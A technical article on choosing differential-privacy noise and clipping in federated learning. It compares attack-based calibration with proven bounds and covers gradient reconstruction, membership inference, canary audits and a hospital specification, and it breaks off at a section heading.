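# Setting differential-privacy noise in federated learning by testing attacks, and the risks of stopping at the least noise that passes

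## How noise and clipping protect a client's update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held separately by many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. Attackers can still infer a lot about the data from that change. The standard defence is to cap the size of each change and add random noise, and differential privacy is the mathematical framework for measuring how much the noise conceals. More noise conceals more but makes the model less accurate, so practitioners have to choose a level. Some attack their own system at several noise levels and keep the lowest one at which the attacks fail. Others calculate the level from a proven limit on what any attack can achieve.

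### One round of training

In each round of training, the server sends the model's current weights to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the resulting change in the weights. The server averages these changes and adds the average to the model. In a simpler variant, each client computes and sends a single gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the model's error changes with each weight. Both kinds of message count as a client update. An attacker can often work out one from the other. *Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of gradient leakage, notes that a server that sees a client's new weights can estimate the gradient if it knows the client's learning rate, the step size of training.

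A single linear unit with two inputs is enough to show the leak. The unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a bias b, and outputs s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Write L for the model's error on one record. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂s) · xⱼ and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂s.

Dividing a weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the common factor ∂L/∂s and leaves the input xⱼ. Suppose the record is (1, 0.5) and ∂L/∂s is 2. The client sends two weight gradients and the bias gradient, (2, 1, 2). The server divides the first two numbers by the third and recovers the record exactly, without any search. If the client instead sends the changes to its weights and bias after one step, the learning rate multiplies all three numbers and cancels too.

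Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the same division works on a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, provided the error signal reaching the layer has at least one nonzero entry. If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, an attacker can repeat the division layer by layer back to the original input. The method needs the gradient of a single record. When a client averages gradients over a batch and several records activate the same unit, the quotient is a weighted mixture of those records. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARES* how a malicious server can avoid this mixing by choosing the weights it sends out so that different records activate different units.

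### Clipping and noising

The defence has two steps. The first scales down any update u whose length exceeds a set value C, the clipping norm:

ũ = u · min(1, C/‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The second adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σC, to every coordinate:

û = ũ + N(0, σ²C²I).

The factor σ is the noise multiplier. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) built clipping and noise into federated training, adding the noise to the average of the clipped updates. Their algorithm is still the usual starting point.

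The update (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. With C = 1.5, clipping halves it to (1, 0.5, 1). The division attack still returns (1, 0.5), because clipping shrinks every number by the same factor. Geiping and colleagues' attack on deeper networks is also unaffected by length, since it compares only the directions of gradients. Clipping alone therefore conceals very little. Its purpose is to cap how far one client can move the result, so that a known amount of noise can hide that movement.

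Take σ = 1, so the noise has standard deviation 1.5, and suppose the three random draws are −0.9, 1.8 and 0.6. The noisy update is (0.1, 2.3, 1.6), and dividing its first two entries by the third gives about (0.06, 1.44), which does not resemble the record. At σ = 0.1 the same draws are ten times smaller, so the noisy update is (0.91, 0.68, 1.06) and the division gives about (0.86, 0.64), which is fairly close to the record.

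Doubling C doubles both the largest possible update and the noise, so the protection depends on σ alone. But C strongly affects accuracy, because too small a value distorts most updates and too large a value adds enough noise to obscure them. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, report that researchers often set C at a percentile of the clients' update lengths, such as the 95th, and that the best percentile varies a lot with the model and the data.

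The total noise also grows with the size of the model. If the noise has standard deviation σC in each of d coordinates, its total length is about σC√d. For a tiny network of 13,700 weights, that is about 117σC, while the clipped update has length at most C. Training can still work because the server adds up updates from many clients. If n clients broadly agree, the length of their summed updates approaches nC, but noise that the server adds once to the sum does not grow with n. A large federation can therefore train with noise that would ruin training in a small one.

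That calculation assumes the server adds noise after aggregation, which is called central noise. The server sees every client's update in the clear, so clients have to trust it. With local noise, each client adds its own noise before sending, so it doesn't need to trust the server. However, the sum then contains noise from all n clients, with a combined standard deviation of √n·σC. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a third option, distributed noise, in which each client adds only a share of the noise and a cryptographic protocol for secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server. With 100 clients and a target of σ = 1 for the sum, each share has standard deviation C/10. If the server somehow saw one client's message alone, the noise on it would be only σ = 0.1, the level at which the toy record above was still recognisable.

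### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomised procedure M on adjacent datasets D and D′, which are alike except for one person's or one record's contribution. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that including the contribution makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small extra probability δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. Researchers commonly set δ around 10⁻⁵ or below. The probabilities come only from the noise, so the inequality holds whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. It also holds after any later processing of the output.

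Whoever sets up the system decides which datasets count as adjacent. Under record-level privacy, adjacent datasets differ in one record, and clients clip each record's gradient separately during local training. Under client-level privacy, they differ in everything one client holds, and clients clip their whole update. McMahan and colleagues chose client-level privacy for a phone-keyboard model because one user may contribute thousands of examples and may type the same sensitive phrase many times. Record-level guarantees weaken quickly in that situation. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that for Gaussian noise, a group of k records has the same protection as a single record with the noise multiplier divided by k. With σ = 5, a phrase that occurs in ten records therefore has, in the worst case, the protection a single record would have with σ = 0.5.

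A record-level guarantee may also fail to hide whether a client took part in a round. *PAC-DP* (2026), which adds record-level noise on each client, explicitly excludes participation from its guarantee. Although record-level privacy and local noise often occur together, as they do in *PAC-DP*, the first concerns what the noise hides and the second concerns whom it is hidden from.

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, points out that these choices can greatly change the reported ε. If each of n clients adds enough noise for a budget of ε against the server, the same noise gives a budget of roughly ε/√n against someone who sees only the aggregated models. With 100 clients, two systems can thus run the same steps with the same noise and publish values of ε that differ tenfold. A reported ε is nearly impossible to interpret unless its level and observer are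 also stated.

### Reconstruction attacks and membership attacks

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the training data themselves. When simple division cannot recover them, the attacker searches for them. Geiping and colleagues start from a dummy image, compute the gradient it would have produced, and repeatedly adjust the image until the direction of its gradient matches that of the client's, with a penalty that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives, and recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network. They could still make out several images from a gradient averaged over 100. Results vary by image, and in one set of examples the attack recovered two photographs of fish clearly but almost nothing of a black swan. According to Gong and colleagues, such passive attacks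 usually work only on batches of fewer than 64 records. Active attacks, in which the server tampers with the model, work on much larger batches. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems if clients check the model's parameters statistically for tampering before they train, but this argument does not cover passive attacks.

In a membership attack, the attacker tries to learn much less. They already have a candidate record or client and want to know whether it was in the training data. Even this can be harmful, for example when membership reveals that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. The attacker computes a score from the output and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members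 the attacker wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. A high TPR at an FPR of 1% should worry a defender, because it means the attacker can identify some members with confidence.

Membership inference is easier than reconstruction and more useful for proofs. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) draws on results showing that a bound on the error rates of membership attacks also limits how often reconstruction can succeed.

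### The limit for a single noisy release

For Gaussian noise, the limit on membership attacks can be calculated exactly. Suppose the attacker knows everything except whether the target client took part, including the other clients' updates, the target's clipped update ũ, and the values of C and σ. The attacker subtracts the other updates from the noisy sum and measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of ũ. This measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, centred on 0 if the target was absent and on the length of ũ, which is at most C, if the target was present.

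A normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. To keep the FPR at 1%, the attacker therefore answers "present" only when the measurement is above 2.33σC. A target whose update has the full length C passes that threshold with probability Φ(1/σ − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For any FPR,

TPR ≤ Φ(1/σ + Φ⁻¹(FPR)).

Dong and colleagues proved that no other test on the same release does better. Their theorem depends on the ratio of the largest possible change to the noise, which here is C/(σC) = 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. They call a ratio of 0.5 (σ = 2) reasonably private, 1 (σ = 1) borderline and 3 (σ = 1/3) basically non-private.

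| σ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | TPR that this (ε, δ) pair alone would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.0 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 4.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 10 | over 99.9% |

The last two columns follow from Dong and colleagues' formulas for converting between Gaussian noise and (ε, δ). At σ = 5 the two limits nearly agree. At σ = 1 the (ε, δ) pair would allow an attack to find 80% of members, but the noise that produced the pair allows only 9.2%. The pair's limit is higher because it must hold for every mechanism that satisfies the pair, including some that leak far more than Gaussian noise. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same effect in a full training run, where the true limit was 61% at an FPR of 10% but the published style of guarantee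 suggested 99.95%. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, similarly calculated that the guarantee behind the 2020 US Census's much-criticised ε of 19.61 is, at an FPR of 1%, as strict as a pure ε of about 4.25.

The formula covers a single release, and each further round that uses the same data raises the limit. It also assumes the attacker is trying to tell whether a client took part. With local noise, the server sees each message separately and may instead try to tell which of two possible datasets produced it. Two clipped updates can point in opposite directions and lie 2C apart, so 2/σ replaces 1/σ in the formula, and the limit at σ = 1 rises from 9.2% to 37%.

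### Two ways of choosing σ

In bound-based calibration, the practitioner chooses a target, either a value of ε or a ceiling on attack success, and computes the noise level σ that meets it. In empirical calibration, the practitioner runs a reconstruction or membership attack at a series of noise levels and keeps the lowest one at which the measured success is about zero.

People turn to attack testing because they want more accurate models. Kulynych and colleagues give 2 to 10 as the conventional range of ε for models that are meant to be useful, but accuracy can fall sharply even in that range. Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned a language model of about a billion parameters across 1,000 simulated clients to label sentences as positive or negative, with client-level privacy. With a fixed clipping norm, the model was right 84.6% of the time at ε = 8, 63.9% at ε = 4 and 55.8% at ε = 2, where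 random guessing would score about 50%. Clipping caused some of that loss. When they let the norm shrink during training, accuracy at ε = 2 rose to 70.5%. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, Cyffers cites 39.2% accuracy for a model trained privately at ε = 8, compared with around 90% without privacy.

Training with many users can avoid much of the accuracy loss that noise causes. With 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues matched the accuracy of their non-private model at ε = 4.6, though they had to process 5,000 users a round instead of 100, which took about sixty times the computation. A federation of four hospitals has too few participants to do this.

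Attacks often fail in tests at noise levels where ε guarantees almost no protection. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Toward Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, ran a membership attack against four clients training an image classifier. The attack was right 76% of the time without noise and 56% with local noise at a record-level ε of 8.6. On its own, that ε rules out only accuracies above 99.98%, so someone with a model to deliver is inclined to treat 56% as the real risk and disregard the bound. There is also evidence that ε is a poor guide to reconstruction in particular. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, compared Gaussian noise with noise that perturbs only an update's direction, and found that the same ε gave different reconstruction errors.

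An attack accuracy of 56% is compatible with two explanations for a gap that wide, and they call for opposite decisions about noise. The worst case behind the guarantee may not arise in the data at hand, so the extra noise would add little protection. Or the attack may be much weaker than the best one available, and reducing the noise would leave clients exposed to a stronger one. Cyffers acknowledges that large values of ε hold up well against attacks in practice and thinks the reasons deserve study, but warns that privacy measures based only on known attacks are unlikely to remain valid as machine learning advances.

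## Deciding which attacker and which kind of failure to test for

A failed attack is evidence about only one attacker, with one view of the training and one definition of success. A team that chooses these after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes the noise look sufficient. The team therefore has to decide before any run what the attacker sees, whether they interfere with training, what they already know, and what counts as a breach.

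### What the attacker sees

In plain federated learning, the server receives every client's update separately, but with secure aggregation it receives only their sum. Other clients see the model the server sends out each round, and a customer who uses the finished model through a website sees only its answers. Someone who has the separate updates can compute the sum, the model and the answers, so noise that protects the separate updates protects everything else too. But a test on the finished model's answers doesn't show what a server could learn from the updates.

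Suppose four hospitals train a model together, and the attacker wants to know whether one hospital's data include a certain patient. In the worst case, that hospital's clipped updates with and without the patient lie 2C apart. If each hospital adds local noise at σ = 1, the noise has standard deviation C on one update and 2C on the sum of four. Alternatively, the server can add noise of 2C to the sum itself. Putting these distances into the formula for a single release gives the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1%:

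| What the attacker sees | Each hospital adds noise of C | The server adds noise of 2C |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's update | 37% | no limit |
| Only the sum, or the model made from it | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| The sum, seen by another hospital in the group | 12% | 9.2% |
| Only the model's answers | at most 9.2% | at most 9.2% |

Central noise doesn't protect against the server. Secure aggregation makes local noise more effective because the server sees only the sum of the updates. A participating hospital has a slight advantage over an outsider because it can subtract the noise it added.

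Keeping the data at the hospitals doesn't protect the finished model. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked two published chest X-ray classifiers using only the classifiers' outputs and one other public model for comparison. The attacks reached areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.61 and 0.65, where AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random training-set member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made the task easier, although a real attacker could often exploit the same difference.

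### Whether the server only watches

A server that tampers with the model can learn more than a server that only studies what it receives. In one such attack, the server adjusts the model to increase its error on a candidate record. If the client holds that record, its next round of training sharply reduces the error, and the server can see this in the update. The server can also withhold other clients' contributions from the target client, so that the target's model keeps more traces of its own data.

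In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022), the final version of their 2020 study, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro measured how much such tampering helps. Four clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. The figures are the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, and random guessing would get 50%.

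| Noise | Model accuracy | Server watches | Server tampers | Client watches | Client tampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 84% | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| Local, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| Central, ε = 5.8 | 69% | not tested | not tested | 58% | 52% |

The experiments left out the server under central noise because that design assumes a trusted server. Both kinds of noise brought the attacks close to chance and lowered model accuracy by 13 or 14 points. Under local noise, the tampering server scored 53%, which was lower than the watching server's 58%. A server that can tamper can also choose just to watch, so its best attack must score at least 58%, and the measured 53% understates what a malicious server could achieve.

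The same noise did little against property inference, an attack that looks for a trait shared by many of a client's records. Naseri and colleagues trained a model to classify faces by gender, then tried to infer the race of the people in a client's photographs. Local noise at ε = 10.7 made no significant difference to the attack, because it hides single records and the trait was spread over many. Central noise hides a client's whole contribution and should have worked, but with ten clients the model reached only 57% accuracy at ε = 4.7. At ε = 8.1 the model's accuracy rose to 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%. A team that worries about such traits has to test property inference separately.

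### What the attacker already knows

The theoretical limit assumes an attacker who knows everything except the one fact in question. Real attackers know less, but a test should give the attacker anything a real one could plausibly obtain, including the training code, C and σ, and usually similar data for training comparison models.

The attacker's knowledge also includes the candidate record, or part of it. Knolle and colleagues gave their attacker only basic facts about emergency patients, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and in another test only one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram. Attacks were generally less successful with these partial records, but some patients remained highly identifiable. The follow-up *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's records also shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later records,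 even after their health has changed. An attacker with a more recent scan may therefore not need the scan used in training.

### When a reconstruction counts as a success

Reconstructions are rarely exact, so someone has to decide how close is close enough. *Gradients Stand-in for Defending Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the four usual measures for images. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts that error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

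PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE),

in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the structure of the two images, and a perceptual distance called LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained neural network extracts from them. Researchers have not agreed on which to report. *FEDLAD* (2024), a framework for evaluating these attacks, lists four well-known attack papers that each used a different combination.

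A practitioner then chooses a cut-off, and the choice can decide how much noise seems necessary. For the record (1, 0.5) from the earlier example, with the same three random draws, the division attack returns (0.93, 0.57) at σ = 0.05, (0.86, 0.64) at σ = 0.1 and (0.73, 0.77) at σ = 0.2. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the PSNR values are about 22.7, 17.0 and 11.4 decibels. A team that counts 20 decibels or more as success would conclude that σ = 0.1 stops the attack. With a cut-off of 15 decibels, it would need σ = 0.2, twice as much noise for the same attack and data.

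These measures are also poor guides to what people can recognise. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had five people judge each reconstruction across four attacks and five sets of images. For CIFAR-100, they ranked 14 classifiers by leakage, using human judgement and each measure in turn. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 between the SSIM and human rankings and 0.40 between the LPIPS and human rankings. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that the SSIM and human rankings put two classifiers in the same order only about 65% of the time.

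Sun and colleagues got closer to human judgement by testing whether a separately trained classifier could still name the object in the reconstruction. With a classifier that was 82% accurate on ordinary images, the correlation with human judgement was 0.70. This suggests defining an attack's success by the harm it causes, for example whether a reviewer can match a reconstructed X-ray to the right patient. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of gradient inversion, similarly warns that common measures can miss small but significant leaks. For example, a blurred X-ray with a low PSNR might still show a pacemaker.

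### Why membership attacks can succeed when reconstruction fails

At σ = 0.2, the division attack does not reach the 15-decibel cut-off, but the limit for a single release still allows a membership attack to identify 99.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The difference comes from how much of the noise each attacker faces. Someone reconstructing a record has to work out many coordinates of the update, each with its own noise. A membership attacker already has the candidate record, so they can measure only along the direction of the update it would produce and ignore the noise in other directions.

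The larger the model, the more the total length of the noise exceeds the noise in any single direction. With a million weights, σ = 0.01 and an update of length 1, the noise is about ten times as long as the update, which may be enough to defeat a reconstruction attack. But in the direction that matters to a membership attacker, the noise is only a hundredth of the signal. A team that tests only reconstruction attacks could therefore choose noise that gives almost no protection against membership attacks.

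### Average success and the most exposed person

Testing membership directly avoids that mistake, but the usual scores can hide serious leaks. An attack that is right 55% of the time may do slightly better than chance on every record, or it may always be right about one record in ten and do no better than chance on the rest (10% + 90%/2 = 55%).

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate the problem with averaging attack success over all members. They describe a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the training data and a 0 otherwise, and releases nothing else. That person has no privacy. But if the data contain 25,000 members, the attacker can identify only one of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.004%. Adding more people lowers the TPR further without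 helping the person exposed. Reporting TPR at a low false positive rate doesn't solve this, because the TPR is still an average over all members.

Aerni and colleagues then showed that ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. They trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. They used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), in which the attacker trains shadow models with and without a target record, fits a normal curve to each group's confidence on that record, and checks which curve better fits the attacked model's confidence. Of the 20,000 models, 64 served as shadow models and the other 19,936 were attacked.

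The attack's true-positive rate (TPR) was about 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when all the photographs were pooled. When each photograph was measured separately across thousands of models, the TPR for the most exposed one was 99.9%. The most exposed photographs were typically mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model can't predict such labels from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise them.

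### Building canaries

Few teams can train 20,000 models, and averaging over more records doesn't solve the problem. Even the 500 most exposed photographs had an average TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 random photographs, each given a random wrong label, as canaries. The attack's success on these canaries closely matched its success on the most exposed real photograph.

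They trained only 64 models and put each canary in the training data of half of them. Each model took a turn as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. With 500 canaries, this made 500 × 64 = 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. A single canary has only 32 non-member trials, far too few to measure such a low rate. Because the method pools the canaries, it works only if they are about equally exposed.

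Canaries also have to be independent of one another. If the canaries were 500 images of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land instead of memorising each one. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern to learn. But they are useless against a defence that ignores labels, so the canary design has to suit the defence.

### Five defences retested

Aerni and colleagues applied this method to five defences without formal guarantees, tuning them for privacy where possible while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher. HAMP scrambles the model's reported confidence, and RelaxLoss stops training from fitting the data too closely. SELENA trains a student model on predictions from models that had not seen the record in question. Data-free distillation trains the student on synthetic images. In self-supervised learning, the model learns most of its features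 without labels. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They compared these with DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every training step. They used a clipping norm of 1 and chose the noise level to preserve accuracy, even when the resulting ε gave no meaningful privacy guarantee.

| Defence | Model accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary test | TPR at 0.1% FPR, adapted attack on canaries |
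|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.2 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.00625 | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.003125 | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

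Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five defenses in the ordinary test but turned out to be among the least safe. Some of the increases in measured leakage came from better attacks. HAMP hides the model's confidence but not its predicted label, so the attack on it tested whether the model still labelled 18 shifted and flipped copies of a photograph correctly. The attack on self-supervised learning targeted the part of the network trained without labels and used unrelated ImageNet photographs as canaries.

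Designing the test for SELENA took the most thought. Mislabelled photographs alone gave a TPR of only 13.8%. When the data also contained a near-duplicate of the mislabelled photograph, the wrong label leaked through predictions on the duplicate, and the TPR rose to 52.7%. SELENA's designers had argued that such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

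DP-SGD did much better at similar accuracy, even though its guarantees were vacuous. At σ = 0.2, with batches of 2,048 photographs and 200 passes through the data, ε was about 3,558. At σ = 0.00625, with batches of 64 and 16 passes, it was about 180 million. Halving σ again and training for 25 passes added only 0.7 points of accuracy, but raised the TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. In the ordinary test, the TPR rose from 2.2% to 4.8%, so a team relying on that test could easily have accepted the lower noise.

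The good results for DP-SGD apply to an attacker who has only the finished model. A server that received the noisy gradients would know far more. At σ = 0.2, its attack on a record in the batch could reach a TPR of up to 99.6% at an FPR of 1% from a single step. The experiments also used one dataset and trained on a single pool of data. They are strong evidence against average-case testing, but they don't establish that σ = 0.2 is safe in a federation.

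### Later extensions and objections

Other papers have adopted the canary design. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), for example, also uses 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) adds that the results of such tests depend on chance and on the choice of attack, and recommends combining several attacks.

Knolle and colleagues extended the analysis from records to patients. Across seven medical datasets, average attack success was close to chance, but some patients were almost perfectly identifiable. Larger models exposed more patients. In a set of skin photographs, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large pretrained one. Patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed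 1% of emergency records as in the data overall. Record-level noise at ε = 1 left some patients above the limit for a single record because they had contributed several. For medical data, the test should therefore add or remove all of a patient's records together.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that these tests overstate the danger because shadow models usually share one limited pool of data. The models then vary less than they would with fresh data, which makes members easier to distinguish. If each model trains on half the pool, the variance can be too small by a factor of two. For the most exposed CIFAR-10 photograph, their simplest correction would reduce the true-positive rate from 99.9% to roughly 90%, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. Whether to apply the correction depends on the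 attacker, because one who knows the pool does face the smaller variation.

They also found that using a single threshold for all records can give some people a much higher FPR than others, and that pooling the scores this way overstated average leakage. To correct this, they rescale each record's scores before pooling so that its non-member scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, object that most candidates in real life are not members, so even a low FPR produces many false accusations. If a share p of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

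precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

They set p at 10% and count an attack as a real threat only if its precision is at least 95%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the average TPR of 4% gives a precision of 82%, which is below their threshold. The most exposed photograph's TPR of 99.9% gives a precision of 99%, which is above it. Their objection is therefore persuasive for the average record but not for the most exposed one.

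Jebreel and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't be sure of someone's confidential details unless the data cover the whole population, because the person might just resemble a member. But they accept that membership alone can be sensitive, as in Knolle and colleagues' example of a model trained only on cancer patients.

### A specification for four hospitals

Suppose the four hospitals are training a chest X-ray classifier and don't fully trust the company that runs the server. They could write down the following before the first run.

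| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The server's operator, who follows the protocol but studies everything received |
| View | Each hospital's noisy update in every round, and every model sent out |
| Knowledge | The code, learning rate, C and σ; the candidate patient's X-rays; a public X-ray collection for shadow models |
| Noise | Local, with each hospital clipping its update and adding noise before sending |
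| Unit of privacy | One patient, with all their X-rays |
| Reconstruction succeeds if | At least three of five reviewers pick the right patient's X-ray out of 20 |
| Membership score | TPR at 1% FPR, measured only on canary patients |
| Canaries | 125 patients per hospital with random wrong diagnoses, each in half of 64 training runs |
| Attacks count as failed if | No reconstruction succeeds, and the membership TPR is at most 2% |

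The noise has to be local because the server sees each update separately. Reviewers who guessed independently would meet the reconstruction criterion only about 0.1% of the time, so even a few successes would be significant. The 500 canary patients give 16,000 non-member trials, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows 160 false accusations. Before relying on the canaries, the hospitals should check that these patients are at least as exposed as unusual real patients, such as those with rare conditions or many scans.

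Each noise level requires 64 training runs, so comparing five levels takes 320. The hospitals could do this in a simulated federation, or save computing time by placing canaries in the real training run. If they later put the classifier online, they should also test an attack by a user who submits a patient's X-ray and sees only the predicted probabilities.

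## Sweeping noise and clipping until the attack fails

Once a team has fixed the attacker and the definition of success, it can search for the least noise that makes the attack fail. Teams usually search over a grid of values for the noise multiplier σ and the clipping norm C.

1. List several values of σ and several of C, and make a cell for every pair.
2. In each cell, clip and noise some sample updates, run the attack and record its success rate.
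3. In each cell, train the model to the end with the same clipping and noise, and record its accuracy.
4. Reject every cell in which the attack succeeded more often than a limit set in advance, which is usually zero.
5. Keep the most accurate of the remaining cells.

Training takes most of the computing time. If the attack targets only the first round, the team can run step 2 before any training and then train only for the cells that pass.

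### Thirty settings for each dataset

Wei, Chow and colleagues (2023) followed this procedure in *Model Cloaking against Gradient Leakage* and called their method ModelCloak. They simulated 1,000 clients. In each round, 100 of them took part and added noise locally to their updates. The clients trained small networks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels), CIFAR-10, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW, here photographs of 62 people at 32 × 32 pixels). For each dataset, they combined six values of σ with five values of C taken from earlier papers, giving 30 combinations.

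In each cell they attacked 100 images in the first round, when gradients are largest and leak most. They took the attack from *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Like Geiping and colleagues' attack, it searches for an image whose gradient matches the client's, but it starts from a small random patch tiled across the image. Each attack ran for at most 300 steps and counted as a failure if the reconstruction error was above 1.4.

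A cap of 300 steps is more than enough for this attack when there is no noise. On MNIST, the attack needed 11.5 steps on average and never more than 19. But in the same comparison, Geiping and colleagues' attack took 3,265 steps on average, so most of its runs would count as failures under the cap. The group used the same cap in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023).

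The attacked gradients probably came from single images. ModelCloak's clients took 100 local training steps before sending an update, but in the 2020 experiments on LFW, the attack's success fell from 100% after one local step to 39% after nine, so an attack on full updates would hardly have worked even without noise. Testing on single-image gradients is reasonable because it favours the attacker.

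Part of the MNIST grid is below. Each cell gives the model's accuracy and then the attack success rate.

| σ | C = 4 | C = 3 | C = 2 | C = 1 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9%, 0% | 86.1%, 0% | 92.2%, 0% | 94.4%, 10% | 94.9%, 60% |
| 5 | 83.5%, 0% | 86.3%, 0% | 93.6%, 0% | 94.9%, 21% | 95.1%, 65% |
| 4 | 86.7%, 0% | 92.3%, 0% | 93.7%, 12.3% | 95.1%, 43% | 95.4%, 70% |
| 3 | 92.6%, 0% | 93.9%, 2% | 94.1%, 28% | 95.7%, 64% | 95.5%, 71% |

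No attack succeeded in nine of the 30 MNIST settings, and the most accurate of those nine was σ = 5 with C = 2. Choosing the same way gave σ = 3 with C = 2 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 2 with C = 3 for LFW. Compared with training without noise, these settings reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 6.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on LFW.

The chosen MNIST cell is next to one where the attack sometimes succeeds. At C = 2, lowering σ from 5 to 4 raises the attack's success rate from 0 to 12.3%. The model gains only 0.1 points of accuracy, which is too little to measure reliably on 10,000 test images, where the sampling error is about 0.25 points. A rate of 12.3% can't come from 100 single attempts, so the experiment probably repeated each attack from several random starts. The 2020 paper used ten.

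The result also depends on requiring an attack success rate of exactly zero. With σ = 3 and C = 3, the model was 93.9% accurate, better than with the chosen setting, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. If Wei and colleagues had accepted a 2% success rate, they would have picked σ = 3 instead of σ = 5. But zero successes in 100 attempts can also occur when the true rate is 2%.

### How the clipping norm changes the result

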